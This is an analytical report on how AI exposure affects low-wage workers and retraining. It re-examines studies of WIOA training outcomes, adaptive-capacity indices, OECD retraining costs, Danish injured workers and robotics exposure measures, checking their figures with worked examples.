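Heck and colleagues found that 15.6 million workers without four-year degrees work in highly exposed occupations, the top quarter by observed exposure. Nearly 11 million of them work in stepping-stone occupations, and six of those occupations account for almost 8 million. About a third of workers in the better-paid occupations are also highly exposed.

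The study reports that only 51% of the pathways from stepping-stone jobs to better-paid jobs are not highly exposed, so 49% are. Heck and colleagues define high exposure for an occupation, but neither their study nor Heck's testimony explains when a pathway counts as highly exposed. The definition matters a lot. If a pathway counts when either end is in the top quarter of occupations by exposure, and the exposure of the two ends is unrelated, about 44% of pathways (1 − 0.75²) would be highly exposed by chance.

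The study's numbers allow a slightly better estimate. Heck testified that 60 million workers are in stepping-stone jobs and that 62% of them, or about 37 million, don't have four-year degrees. Nearly 11 million of those 37 million, about 29%, work in highly exposed occupations. The last column of the table uses that 29% share and the one-third share of better-paid workers who are highly exposed.

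| A pathway counts as exposed if | Expected by chance, a quarter exposed at each end | Expected by chance, using the study's shares |
|---|---|---|
| Either job is highly exposed | 44% | 53% |
| The better-paid job is highly exposed | 25% | 33% |
| Both jobs are highly exposed | 6% | 10% |

These benchmarks are rough, because shares of workers may differ from shares of pathways. A figure of 49% would be strong evidence that exposed jobs lead to exposed jobs under the "both jobs" rule, but under the "either job" rule it would be about what we'd expect if workers moved at random.

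Under the "either job" rule, a pathway counts only once even if both jobs are exposed, so correlated automation would make the figure smaller. If every pathway from an exposed stepping stone led to an exposed better-paid job, this overlap would be as large as possible, and only 33% of pathways would count. The published 51% figure therefore cannot show whether the easiest moves lead to similarly exposed work. It would be more useful to compare how often exposed and unexposed stepping stones lead to exposed jobs.

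Heck's testimony also raises a problem that exposure scores don't measure. A stepping-stone job is valuable partly because of what people learn in it, and it could survive while teaching them less. If the former cashier spends her days supervising a chatbot instead of talking to customers, she may not develop the speaking and persuasion skills that a better job requires. But if the chatbot takes the simple enquiries and leaves her the difficult ones, she would get more practice at the harder part of the job, though she might also find it exhausting.

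### Which workers could adapt?

The cost of losing an exposed job also depends on savings, age and where a person lives. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, combined four characteristics of the workers in each occupation into an index of adaptive capacity:

- **Savings:** median wealth that people can quickly turn into cash, minus unsecured debts.
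- **Skill transferability:** how similar the occupation's skills and activities are to those of other occupations.
- **Local job market:** how densely employed the areas are where its workers live.
- **Age:** the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

They put the four measures on a common scale, averaged them with equal weights and ranked the 356 occupations from 0 to 1. A score of 0.75 means the occupation's average worker has more capacity to adapt than 75% of American workers.

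Using beta to measure exposure, they found that more exposed workers generally had more capacity to adapt, with a correlation of 0.50. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-median capacity. Financial analysts, for example, scored 0.99 for capacity. But 6.1 million of the 37.1 million, or 4.2% of all workers in the sample, were in the bottom quarter for capacity. Many of them are office clerks (0.22) or secretaries (0.14), and Brookings estimates that 86% of the 6.1 million are women.

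These January 2026 figures are still the current ones for the index. Opportunity@Work's *Advancing STAR Mobility in the AI Economy* says that 3.5 million workers without four-year degrees make up 67% of the highly exposed, low-capacity group, which implies a total of about 5.2 million people. This total probably differs from the January one because the April study used observed exposure instead of beta.

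The index does not consider whether the jobs that workers could move to are exposed to AI. Its formula for skill transferability is

transferability = sum of (employment × (1 + projected growth) × similarity) / sum of (employment × (1 + projected growth))

where the sums cover all possible new occupations. The growth forecasts may reflect some effects of AI, but they don't change the weights much. In the invented example below, an office clerk and a care worker can each move into two kinds of work.

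| Possible new work | Employment | Projected growth | AI exposure | Similarity to clerk's job | Similarity to care worker's job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 10 million | −5% | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Care | 10 million | +10% | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The clerk's skills are almost as transferable as the care worker's under the published formula, at 0.63 compared with 0.67. Adding a weight of (1 − exposure) for each kind of work lowers the clerk's score to 0.49 and raises the care worker's to 0.81. The clerk still has plenty of similar jobs to move to, but most are in offices.

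Changing the formula to account for exposed destinations would probably weaken the link between exposure and adaptive capacity without removing it. Exposure has a correlation of 0.59 with savings and 0.43 with living in a dense job market, but only 0.23 with skill transferability. If the change lowered that last correlation to −0.50 and left the others the same, the overall correlation would fall from 0.50 to about 0.17. Highly exposed workers therefore look adaptable mainly because they have savings and live near many employers, and much less because they have safer jobs to go to.

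Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that people with highly transferable skills might have very different options if AI made whole skills redundant across many occupations. The evidence behind the index comes mostly from local layoffs, such as plant closures, that left similar jobs available elsewhere. Brookings therefore suggests the index may be most informative when job losses are isolated. If AI affected many related occupations at once, the number of available jobs might matter more than workers' characteristics.

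### What it takes to reach a safer job

Before chatbots became common, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated how much training workers would need to escape automation. Its *A digital world of work* calls an occupation a "safe haven" if it has a low or medium risk of automation, requires as little retraining as possible, doesn't involve a large pay cut and uses most of the worker's existing skills. Depending on the group of countries, 20% to 50% of high-risk occupations had at least one safe haven that workers could reach with up to six months of training. With up to a year of training, the share rose to 65% to 80%. About ten occupations needed more than a year.

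A five-month course like the cashier's could therefore be long enough for some workers to reach safer work but too short for many others. These figures are averages for whole occupations, and a suitable occupation may have no vacancies nearby.

Lost wages made up about 70% of the cost of training in the OECD's estimates, and the courses themselves made up the rest. The underlying OECD paper puts the minimum cost of moving everyone to safe havens, including lost wages, at 1% to 5% of one year's GDP on average across the countries it covers. Governments, employers and workers could spread this over several years.

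The OECD cites a European study which found that the difference in tasks between two occupations accounted for only about 15% of the cost of switching. Training may therefore leave most of that cost in place, even if it teaches a worker every task in the new job.

A bigger problem is that these older estimates measured safety from a different kind of automation. The OECD advised training people in management and communication because the occupations it considered high-risk consisted mostly of routine tasks. Kanders and colleagues similarly recommended skills such as research and financial analysis. On their map, business and administration was the most common destination for people who left high-risk work in another field. Management, business and finance are now among the groups most exposed to AI. Someone who followed this advice in 2020 may have found better-paid work, but probably not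 work with low AI exposure.

Teaching the most widely used skills has a similar drawback. *Graph-Based Analysis of AI-Driven Labor Market Transitions* (2026), a study of 10,000 Egyptian jobs, counted how many moves between different fields each skill could make possible. If 10 finance jobs and 20 computing jobs require the same skill, it makes 10 × 20 = 200 moves possible. Project planning had the highest count, at more than 330,000. But a skill may make many moves possible and still lead mostly to high-risk jobs, so the study also rates the average risk of those jobs. The count also doesn't measure whether an employer would hire someone who has that skill but none of the others the job requires.

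The most recent American estimate, from a model by the consultancy McKinsey, is that about 11 million workers in declining occupations may need to change occupation over the next decade, with a range of 6 million to 16 million (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026, *Workforce in motion*). Of the 11 million, only about one in seven (about 1.6 million) would have a "direct" path to a growing occupation, with little retraining and no loss of income. Almost half (a little over 5 million) would have an "unpaved" path, with large skill gaps, lower pay or extra qualifications to obtain.

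*AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says* (Gioino, 2026), published in Fortune, reports the figure as one in seven "displaced workers", but nobody has observed these people losing their jobs. Ramírez and colleagues state that the numbers come from a model and depend on its assumptions. The width of the range shows how much the numbers depend on how quickly employers adopt automation.

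As with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecasts, occupations that are expected to grow don't necessarily have low AI exposure. Ramírez and colleagues expect much of the growth to be in healthcare, construction and management, and moving into management might not lower an office worker's exposure. The share of workers who could easily move to a job with low exposure might therefore be higher or lower than one in seven.

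About 85% of the growing jobs in McKinsey's model require a qualification or licence. The law imposes some of these requirements, but others are employers' preferences, which companies could drop. A displaced clerk who already has most of the skills for a healthcare job may therefore be unable to get it without a certificate, while another office job requires only experience.

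## Does it pay to retrain for AI-exposed work?

A displaced worker might sensibly choose an AI-exposed job if it pays enough, even if they might lose it later. Hyman and colleagues studied whether American trainees who aim for such jobs earn more. They released a first version of their paper in August 2025 and later revised it to cover more years and put more weight on moves away from AI-exposed work.

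### The training records

The Department of Labor records each period that someone spends in a WIOA programme. Hyman and colleagues began with the 1.67 million training spells that ended between 2012 and 2023, some of them under the law that WIOA replaced. The records can show a person's occupation before training, the "target" occupation they hoped training would lead to, and the occupation they entered afterwards. State unemployment insurance records add earnings for the three quarters before the programme and the three after, which the researchers converted to 2010 dollars.

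Only about 108,000 spells, or 6.5%, were usable. Most of the others lacked occupation codes, and the researchers also dropped anyone who had no earnings in one or more of the six quarters. The sample therefore leaves out people who trained and then couldn't find work. Adding people with zero earnings back barely changed the estimated gains, so excluding them doesn't seem to explain the gains. But the exclusion does limit what the study can show about where trainees end up.

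The study calls an occupation highly exposed if it scores above the median on Suitability for Machine Learning, the 2018 measure. These occupations include customer service representatives and office clerks, but also machinists and people who inspect and weigh goods. Language models can do little of a machinist's work. Hyman and colleagues show that the measure mainly tracks routine mental tasks, and accept that their results for earlier years partly reflect ordinary computerisation.

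### Matching trainees with other jobseekers

To estimate what training added, the researchers paired each trainee with someone who had received only job-search help from the Wagner-Peyser service. Both had to have left their programmes in the same calendar year and come from the same broad occupational group and the same fifth of AI exposure. Among those who met these conditions, the researchers picked the person most similar to the trainee in age, sex, education, location and other characteristics. If the trainee then earned $7,500 a quarter and her match earned $6,500, the estimated gain for that pair would be $1,000 a quarter.

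People's earnings often dip just before they enrol in training and would have recovered anyway, so comparing trainees with their own past makes training look too good. Pairing trainees with other jobseekers helps with this problem because the matched jobseekers had a similar dip. On average, the two groups' earnings before the programme differed by no more than about $100 a quarter, even though the researchers hadn't matched on earnings.

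Hyman and colleagues also argue that caseworkers make the comparison more credible. Because a caseworker has to approve training, two similar people may get different decisions partly by luck. The records don't identify the caseworker, so researchers can't strengthen the argument by comparing people who happened to get a strict one with people who got a lenient one. Caseworkers are also supposed to approve people who have the skills to finish a course, and those people may have better prospects even without training. Among people from highly exposed occupations, 30% of trainees had a job when they joined the programme, compared with 20% of their matches.

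### The "29% penalty"

Trainees earned more than their matches whether or not their old or target occupation was highly exposed to AI. The last column of the table gives the gain as a share of the group's average earnings before the programme.

| Group of trainees | Number | Earlier earnings per quarter | Gain per quarter | Gain as share of earlier earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old occupation highly exposed | 53,232 | $10,949 | $1,466 | 13% |
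| Old occupation less exposed | 54,983 | $9,680 | $1,945 | 20% |
| Target occupation highly exposed | 47,358 | $11,530 | $1,039 | 9% |
| Target occupation less exposed | 60,700 | $9,340 | $2,272 | 24% |

According to the study's abstract, trainees who target AI-intensive work face a 29% penalty compared with exposed workers who pursue more general training. But the 29% comes from comparing $1,039 for those trainees with an average of $1,466 for everyone who left a highly exposed occupation, whatever they trained for, so the two groups overlap. The former cashier, who trained for office work, would be in both. An office clerk who trained as a truck driver would be only in the $1,466 group, and a warehouse worker who trained as an office clerk only in the $1,039 group.

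The last two rows of the table don't overlap, and the gap between them is much bigger. Trainees who aimed for highly exposed work gained 54% less than those who aimed for less exposed work ($1,039 compared with $2,272). This comparison still mixes people from different old occupations. The published estimates don't show how people from exposed occupations, like the cashier, fared with each kind of target, because they split trainees by old occupation or by target, but not by both.

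The old occupation may not matter much once the target is known. Suppose everyone who aimed for highly exposed work gained $1,039 and everyone else gained $2,272, whatever they did before. If 65% of people from highly exposed occupations and 27% of the rest aimed for highly exposed work, the average gains would be:

- **From highly exposed occupations:** 0.65 × $1,039 + 0.35 × $2,272 = $1,471
- **From less exposed occupations:** 0.27 × $1,039 + 0.73 × $2,272 = $1,939

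These are almost exactly the published averages. The two shares would also put about 49,400 people in the high-target group, close to the actual 47,358. Other combinations could also fit, but if these shares are right, workers from exposed occupations gain less from training mainly because more of them train for exposed work again.

It's harder to say why the target occupation makes such a difference. Truck drivers and licensed practical nurses are both in the less exposed half, and both need a licence. A course that leads to a licence may raise pay by letting people into a job that is closed to others, and AI exposure may have nothing to do with it. Many trainees also end up in a different job from their target.

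In the Harvard Gazette, Karen Ni cautiously suggests that AI-exposed workers tend to do better if they train for less exposed jobs. She warns against generalising to all workers, because the trainees mostly had fairly low incomes, averaging about $40,000 a year.

### Moves up and down the exposure scale

More trainees came from the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations than from any other fifth. Hyman and colleagues report that most trainees moved to work at least as exposed as their old job, and that few returned to exactly the same occupation. A similar pattern could arise by chance, so these moves alone don't show that training leads people into AI-exposed work.

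Someone who starts in the top fifth can only stay there or fall, and someone who starts in the bottom fifth can only stay or rise. Suppose trainees started in equal numbers from each fifth and took jobs at random, with an equal chance of landing in any fifth. Everyone from the bottom fifth would end up in an equally or more exposed fifth, as would 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of people from the next four. The average is 60%, so "most" trainees would move to equal or higher exposure even if neither their training nor their old job had any influence. (The real benchmark is probably somewhat different, since trainees neither start nor finish in equal numbers across the fifths.)

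Random placement would also move 80% of people in the top fifth to a lower fifth. A better test of training would compare the share of trainees who stayed in the top fifth with the share among matched jobseekers, who faced the same limits. Jacobs and Canedy used the older routine-task measure and found that WIOA rarely moved people into work that was harder to automate.

### The AI Retrainability Index

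Hyman and colleagues also ranked occupations by how well their former workers retrain for more AI-intensive jobs that pay more. For each old occupation *i*, the index adds up the results for every new occupation *j*:

index for *i* = sum over all *j* of (1/nᵢⱼ) × (extra change in exposure) × (rescaled pay gain)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of trainees who moved from *i* to *j*. The extra change in exposure is the trainees' change minus their matches' change, in standard deviations. The pay gain is also relative to the matches, and the researchers rescale it to run from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best. They say the 1/nᵢⱼ term captures how likely each move is, but as printed it gives common moves less weight than rare ones.

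The rescaling stops two negative numbers from multiplying into a positive one, but it also has odd consequences. Suppose pay effects range from −20% to +60%. An effect of −4% then becomes (−4 + 20)/80 = 0.2. The table shows what four invented moves would contribute, ignoring the 1/nᵢⱼ term.

| Extra change in exposure | Effect on pay | Rescaled pay gain | Contribution to index |
|---|---|---|---|
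| +0.5 | +60% | 1.0 | +0.50 |
| +0.5 | −4% | 0.2 | +0.10 |
| −0.5 | −4% | 0.2 | −0.10 |
| −0.5 | +60% | 1.0 | −0.50 |

The index counts a move to more exposed work in an occupation's favour, even if the move lowers pay. Among moves to less exposed work, it counts the best-paid ones most heavily against the occupation. The index may be useful for finding occupations whose workers can move into AI-intensive work, but it would be a bad guide for someone trying to avoid a second job loss.

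The rankings show the problem. Only three of the 23 broad groups have a positive score: law; computing and mathematics; and arts, design and media. Law ranks first. Its largest occupation in the sample is paralegals, who often became insurance claims clerks, a job that Hyman and colleagues themselves say machines could presumably do. Healthcare support ranks 20th, although nursing assistants often raised their pay by qualifying as registered nurses, with little change in exposure. Office and administrative support ranks 22nd, partly because customer service representatives tended to move into physical work.

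The study's estimate that 25% to 40% of occupations are "AI retrainable" comes from a simpler count. An occupation qualifies if its trainees, on average, do at least as well as their matches in both AI exposure and pay, each measured against its old level. The abstract refers to workers "moving to more AI-intensive occupations", but the count also includes occupations whose trainees' exposure rose no more than their matches' did.

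Hyman and colleagues call the range surprisingly large. But if training affected neither pay nor exposure, trainees would still do better than their matches on each about half the time, and on both about a quarter of the time. The table compares that 25% with the study's results on the 2018 measure and on beta.

| Share counted as retrainable | 2018 measure | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| All trainees | 29% | 34% |
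| Trainees from highly exposed occupations | 26% | 28% |
| All occupations | 26% | 39% |
| Highly exposed occupations | 21% | 23% |

The shares for highly exposed workers and occupations are all close to 25%. The higher figures could also arise without much successful retraining for AI-intensive work. If training raised pay in most occupations and had no effect on exposure, between 25% and 50% of occupations would still qualify.

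### What changed in the revision

The revised version, issued by the National Bureau of Economic Research, extends the data to 2024 and to 1.9 million training spells. Hyman and colleagues ask whether workers do better by learning to work with AI or by moving to occupations less exposed to it. They find that the gain for trainees from highly exposed occupations rose from about $900 a quarter before 2020 to $2,900 by 2022–2024. Trainees from less exposed occupations had high gains throughout. The new abstract omits the 29% penalty and refers to "a large share" of occupations instead of the 25–40% range.

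Hyman and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to moves into less exposed occupations, and to a lesser extent to more courses in skills that complement AI. This is compatible with the first version's finding that most trainees moved to equal or higher exposure, because that finding covered all trainees, including those from the least exposed occupations, who could not move any lower. The first version also concluded that exposed workers adapt mostly by avoiding AI.

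More frequent moves alone probably don't explain why exposed workers' gain from such moves rose to $2,900. If the gain from each kind of move had stayed the same, moves to less exposed work would already have had to be worth at least $2,900 before 2020. If they were worth exactly that, everyone would have had to make one by 2022–2024. It's more likely that each move came to pay better.

That matters because the later years were unusual. In the first version of their paper, Hyman and colleagues found that the gains came largely from the years when employers were shortest of staff, and suggested that a training certificate is more valuable when firms are considering applicants they would normally reject. A large review by David Card and co-authors found some evidence of the opposite, that such programmes work better when jobs are scarce. If Hyman and colleagues are right, someone finishing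 a course in a weaker job market shouldn't count on $2,900 a quarter. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so chatbots can't explain all of the increase.

The gains also cover only the first three quarters after the programme, which is too short to show whether they grow, fade or end in another layoff. They don't account for pay lost during training either. Trainees from highly exposed occupations spent about 1.9 quarters longer in their programmes than their matches. If a trainee gave up just one quarter's earnings of $10,949, she would need about seven and a half quarters of the $1,466 gain to make it back, before counting the cost of the course.

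Some better evidence may come from California. Hyman and the economist Till von Wachter plan to study how well the state's programmes prepare people for AI-intensive jobs, according to the California Policy Lab's *AI and the Future of Work*. They will look at whether people find work, what they earn, and whether the new job is in an occupation or industry that uses AI.

### The randomised evaluation

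Random assignment avoids the main weakness of matching, because chance decides who can get training. Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* reports a randomised evaluation of the Workforce Investment Act, WIOA's predecessor. Between November 2011 and April 2013, job centres in 28 randomly chosen areas assigned more than 34,000 jobseekers to one of three groups. The first could get only basic services, such as job listings. The second could also get "intensive" services, such as one-to-one help from staff. The third could get both and apply for funded training. These restrictions lasted 15 months.

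Access to funded training didn't detectably raise earnings or employment over the next 30 months. Mathematica calls the result inconclusive because many people who couldn't get this funding still took training, which they paid for with other grants or their own money. Of those with access to funded training, 50% enrolled in a course, compared with 41% of those who could get only basic and intensive services.

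Training rates in the two groups differed by only nine percentage points, which is too small a gap to rule out the gains that Hyman and colleagues estimated. If training raised each trainee's earnings by $1,466 a quarter, the groups' average earnings would differ by only about $130 a quarter (0.09 × $1,466), which the evaluation could easily have missed. The jobseekers also enrolled when unemployment was around 8%, and the matched estimates for exposed workers are lower before 2020 too.

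The evaluation suggests that part of the matched gain may come from something other than training. Intensive services raised earnings by about $3,300 over three years in government employment records and by $7,100 over two and a half years in the survey, or roughly $275 to $710 a quarter. Trainees in the later study had caseworkers and access to intensive services, while their matches may have had little more than basic job-search services. If the difference in help was similar to that in the evaluation, it could account for between a fifth and a half of the $1,466 gain.

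Other trials have also found smaller gains than the matched estimates. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs*, by the independent researcher David Roodman and Anthropic's Maxim Massenkoff, combines 56 randomised American studies. On average, offering someone a training place raised their earnings by about $1,000 a year and cost about $13,000. The matched estimate for exposed workers is almost $5,900 a year. Some of the gap arises because not everyone offered a place takes it. But even if only half of the people offered a place trained because of the offer, the gain per trainee would be about $2,000 a year.

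The same review found gains several times larger from "sector programmes", which work with employers in a growing industry and place people directly in jobs there. Attempts to copy them have often failed. The review covers stand-alone training programmes and leaves out apprenticeships, according to the news outlet Work Shift, so its average doesn't apply to every way of changing occupation.

None of this evidence shows whether the cashier should choose an exposed occupation. The evaluation of WIOA's predecessor predates today's exposure scores, and its estimates don't separate office courses from truck driving. The randomised evidence is mainly a reason to be cautious about the size of the matched gains. The difference in gains between high-exposure and low-exposure targets may be more reliable, because subtracting one from the other removes any bias that affects both groups equally. Some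 bias would remain if, say, the most determined trainees chose nursing.

### Injured workers in Denmark

The most encouraging evidence on moving into mental work comes from people who could no longer do physical work. *Changing Tracks* (Humlum, Munch and Plato, 2023) followed Danish workers from 1995 to 2017 to see what happened after accidents at work. The injuries caused lasting earnings losses of about 40%. Within ten years, about 13% of the injured workers had enrolled in a degree or other formal qualification, usually a four-year bachelor's programme. Hardly any took short courses.

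Workers who choose to study may be more able than those who don't, so Humlum and colleagues compared injured Danish workers whose vocational training gave them direct entry to a degree with those whose training didn't. For example, a trained carpenter can go straight into a bachelor's degree in construction architecture. Training as a landscape gardener is similar in other ways but doesn't give direct entry to any degree, so an injured gardener would first have to finish high school. The two groups had similar earnings among workers who were never injured, and among injured workers too old to consider a degree. The later difference in earnings among younger injured workers is therefore probably due to education.

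Injured workers who took a degree because they had access to one moved into mental work and earned 25% more than before the injury. Without access, they would have ended up entirely on disability benefits. The subsidies paid for themselves about four times over because the state collected taxes from these workers instead of paying them benefits.

Many of these injured workers must have moved into jobs with higher AI exposure than carpentry or gardening, and the returns were large. But they had few alternatives, whereas a displaced cashier in good health can drive a truck or stock shelves, so an office course pays only if it leads to a better job than those. The injured workers also studied for years, with free tuition and income support, and the data end well before chatbots could do much of the work they trained for.

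In the American Economic Association's *Rebuilding careers* (2025), Humlum notes that the workers also chose degrees that built on their experience, and that no craft workers or coal miners took up programming. Humlum stresses that the programmes "are not short or cheap". A five-month course like the cashier's is a very different investment, so the Danish results are no reason to expect similar gains from it.

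About half of injured workers aged 20 to 25 went on to higher education, compared with 6% of those in their forties and almost nobody over 50. Humlum and colleagues estimate that subsidies would pay for themselves for 34% of the workers in their forties, and that the next person in that age group to take a degree would gain about $75,000. Distance from a college and lack of money seem to explain some of the gap. Four years without a full wage would probably be an even bigger obstacle for a 41-year-old American supporting a household.

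## Did US retraining move people into work that is harder to automate?

Jacobs and Canedy concluded that WIOA "rarely" moves people into work that is less exposed to automation. They looked at changes in both pay and tasks, because trainees can earn more and still end up in work that is as easy to automate as the work they left. Their records cover about 23 million periods that people spent in WIOA programmes between 2017 and 2023. Only about 5% of these periods included any training, so most of their results describe people who did not retrain.

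### An index of pay and routine work

Jacobs and Canedy gave each person a score that they call the Retrainability Index. (It is unrelated to the AI Retrainability Index of Hyman and colleagues, despite the name.) Half of the weight goes to pay and half to routine tasks:

index = 0.5 × change in pay − 0.25 × change in routine mental work − 0.25 × change in routine manual work

Each change can range from −1 to 1, and someone who returns to the same occupation at the same pay scores zero. The routine scores come from work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor. These scores measure mental and manual routine separately, while the older formula for routine task intensity combines everything into one number.

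Suppose a call-centre worker becomes a machine operator, with invented changes of +0.2 for pay, −0.2 for routine mental work and +0.4 for routine manual work. Her index is 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.05. The study would count this as a success because the index is above zero, even though her work has become more routine on balance.

The pay term compares average quarterly pay in the three quarters before the programme and the four quarters after it. It uses a nearly logarithmic scale, so a rise from $2,000 to $4,000 a quarter counts for about as much as a rise from $10,000 to $20,000. This helps trainees' scores, because before the programme they earned about half as much as other participants.

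The index can be calculated only for records with an occupation code and earnings from both before and after the programme. Only about 230,000 of the 23 million records (1%) have all of these, though the share is 7.6% for trainees. Jacobs and Canedy weighted these records to resemble all participants in age, sex, race, education and several other respects, but not in where they lived. That matters because Mississippi accounts for 1.5% of all the records but, judging by the study's state-by-state figures, more than a third of those with an index.

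The index also leaves out people who finished a programme but did not find work. Jacobs and Canedy expect this to make the results look better than they should.

### Does "rarely" fit the results?

Among participants with adequate records, 27% returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry. Jacobs and Canedy treat this as a sign that WIOA does little to help people change direction. But going back to one's old field is normal after losing a job, and around 40% of the displaced workers in Robinson's study did not change occupation at all. (The two figures come from different occupation codes, so they are only roughly comparable.)

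Trainees moved into less routine work more often than "rarely" suggests. After training, 39% were in work with less routine mental content, 29% were in work with less routine manual content, and 76% earned more in real terms. Among participants who did not train, only 22% moved to less routine work. Jacobs and Canedy call the difference slight, but 39% is more than three-quarters higher than 22%.

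However, these shares don't show how many trainees moved to *more* routine work. If 27% of trainees stayed in the same occupation, as in the wider group, and the other 73% were equally likely to move to more or less routine work, about 36% would end up in less routine work by chance. The actual share is slightly higher than that for mental work and lower for manual work. If 27% did stay, up to 44% of trainees (73% − 29%) moved to work that was more routine on the manual measure.

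The averages tell a similar story. In the table, a positive number in either routine column means that people's work became more routine.

| Group | Change in pay | Change in routine mental work | Change in routine manual work | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | +0.17 | +0.02 | +0.06 | 0.06 |
| Other participants | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.04 |

Jacobs and Canedy describe the trainees' routine scores as modest improvements, which seems to be a slip. Their formula subtracts the routine terms, and the calculation matches the published index only if the +0.06 lowers it: 0.5 × 0.17 − 0.25 × 0.02 − 0.25 × 0.06 = 0.065. If the two routine changes were improvements, the index would be about 0.105. Elsewhere in the paper, they interpret a positive score for job-readiness training as a move into more routine work.

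Many trainees moved to less routine work, so it is wrong to say that individuals rarely did. For the programme as a whole, "rarely" is if anything too favourable, because trainees' work became slightly more routine on average and all of their gain on the index came from pay.

Even the gain in pay is a doubtful measure of what training achieved, because it includes any recovery from the usual dip in earnings before a course. The trainees with occupation codes also seem to have done unusually well. Their average change in pay was +0.17, compared with +0.04 in a broader version of the index that uses industries instead of occupations and covers 44% of trainees.

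Jacobs and Canedy also matched about 64,500 trainees with similar participants who had not trained, using the method Hyman and colleagues used to study earnings. Trainees scored 0.009 lower on the index than their matches, which is close to no difference. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earnings gains that Hyman and colleagues found, because a move into more routine work can offset the effect of a pay rise on the index. The comparison is also weak because the two groups differed so much that 62% of the matches reused someone already matched to another trainee.

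Apprentices scored 0.038 higher than their matches, the best result in the study. Their routine scores hardly changed on average, so apprenticeships too seem to have raised pay without making the work less routine.

A person's previous job best predicted success, followed by their previous industry and the local board that ran the programme. Success also became less common with age. The index was positive for 65% of participants aged 20 to 24, 56% of those aged 40 to 44 and 47% of those in their early sixties. At 41, the former cashier would have had a slightly better than even chance of success, mostly because of the possibility of higher pay.

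### Routine tasks or AI exposure?

These findings depend on routine tasks being the right measure of how easily a job can be automated. Jacobs and Canedy give three reasons for not using AI exposure instead. They argue that AI often complements exposed workers, and they point out that exposure is highest in well-paid sectors where WIOA rarely places people and that AI had little or no effect on jobs before 2023, when their data end.

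The point about timing is convincing for judging how well WIOA protected people from automation at the time, but it is less useful to someone who trained in 2022 and hopes to work until 2045. The point about well-paid sectors is weaker, because customer service, the most common occupation among trainees before their courses, is both poorly paid and highly exposed.

Jacobs and Canedy accept that less routine work can be more exposed to AI. Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report found that its Claude model was proficient in large parts of the work of both data entry keyers and database architects. Data entry is among the most routine office work, while designing a database takes judgement. A worker who retrained from one to the other would improve greatly on the routine scale but might still be doing work that AI can largely do.

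Exposure in complex work may be less threatening, though. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that AI speeds up complex work the most, but that this work also needs the most human oversight. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, told Axios that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks. As long as models need an expert to check their work, the database architect may therefore keep her job longer than the keyer, as the routine measure implies. That could change quickly, since models are improving fast.

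### Where the trainees went

Before training, the most common occupations were customer service representatives (4.2% of trainees), cashiers (3.5%) and labourers who move freight and stock (2.6%). Afterwards, truck driving was by far the most common, followed by a group of healthcare jobs.

Jacobs and Canedy do not publish scores for how routine each destination occupation is, so the table uses two other measures from *How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026). One is the paper's robotics score, and the other is a version of Felten's AIOE that covers only language models. On both, zero is the average for all occupations in the comparison, and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The table gives averages for broad job families because the paper does not list both scores for each occupation.

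| Destination | Share of trainees | Job family | Language-model exposure | Robotics exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy truck drivers | 16.1% | Transportation and material moving | −0.73 | 1.01 |
| Registered nurses | 5.2% | Healthcare practitioners | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Licensed practical nurses | 4.8% | Healthcare practitioners | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Customer service representatives | 3.2% | Office and administrative support | 0.69 | −0.69 |
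| Medical assistants | 3.1% | Healthcare support | −0.36 | 0.00 |

Family averages can be misleading for a single job. The healthcare practitioner family includes surgeons and pharmacists as well as nurses. Truck drivers are probably even more exposed to robotics than the table suggests, since they rank seventh out of 774 occupations on that measure.

About a third of trainees went into these five occupations. Weighted by the number of trainees in each, their average exposure is −0.29 for language models and +0.45 for robotics. A customer service representative who becomes a truck driver goes from 0.69 to −0.73 on the language-model measure and from −0.69 to 1.01 on the robotics measure. She has moved into one of the occupations most exposed to robotics in the country, though her retraining would look like a move away from automation if judged by language-model exposure alone.

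The averages depend heavily on the truck drivers, who make up half of the people in the table and whose share may be overstated. Among the much larger group of trainees with industry codes, the share working in truck transportation rose from 1.0% before training to 6.2% after. Some drivers work for shops and manufacturers, which would explain part of the gap between 6.2% and 16.1%. In these records, more trainees also went to work in hospitals, clinics and nursing homes, and fewer worked in restaurants.

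The choice of measure also affects how exposed healthcare jobs look. Healthcare support jobs are about average in their exposure to robotics and below average in their exposure to language models, although Jacobs and Canedy, citing David Deming, describe support roles such as nursing assistants as highly vulnerable to automation. Low pay and few chances of promotion seem better reasons to worry about people who train for these jobs.

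### How to measure exposure to robots

Sartor and colleagues adapted Felten's method of scoring jobs by the abilities they require. They used 78 research papers, industry reports and standards to list 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects, moving over terrain and planning a route. A language model then rated how closely each capability relates to each of 52 human abilities in O\*NET, from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (strongly related). The researchers averaged 20 ratings for each pair and rescaled them to a 0–1 scale.

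Adding up an ability's ratings across the 16 capabilities gives its relatedness to robotics, which could be anywhere from 0 to 16. An occupation's score is then the weighted average of these totals:

robotics exposure = sum of (relatedness × weight of ability in the job) / sum of weights

The weight is higher if the ability is important in the job and if the job requires a high level of it. The simplified example below uses real relatedness figures and invented weights.

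| Ability | Relatedness to robotics | Weight for truck driver | Weight for customer service representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial orientation | 11.75 | 50% | 10% |
| Control precision | 7.39 | 40% | 10% |
| Speaking clearly to convey ideas | 1.54 | 10% | 50% |
| Reading comprehension | 1.06 | 0% | 30% |
| **Score before standardising** | | **8.99** | **3.00** |

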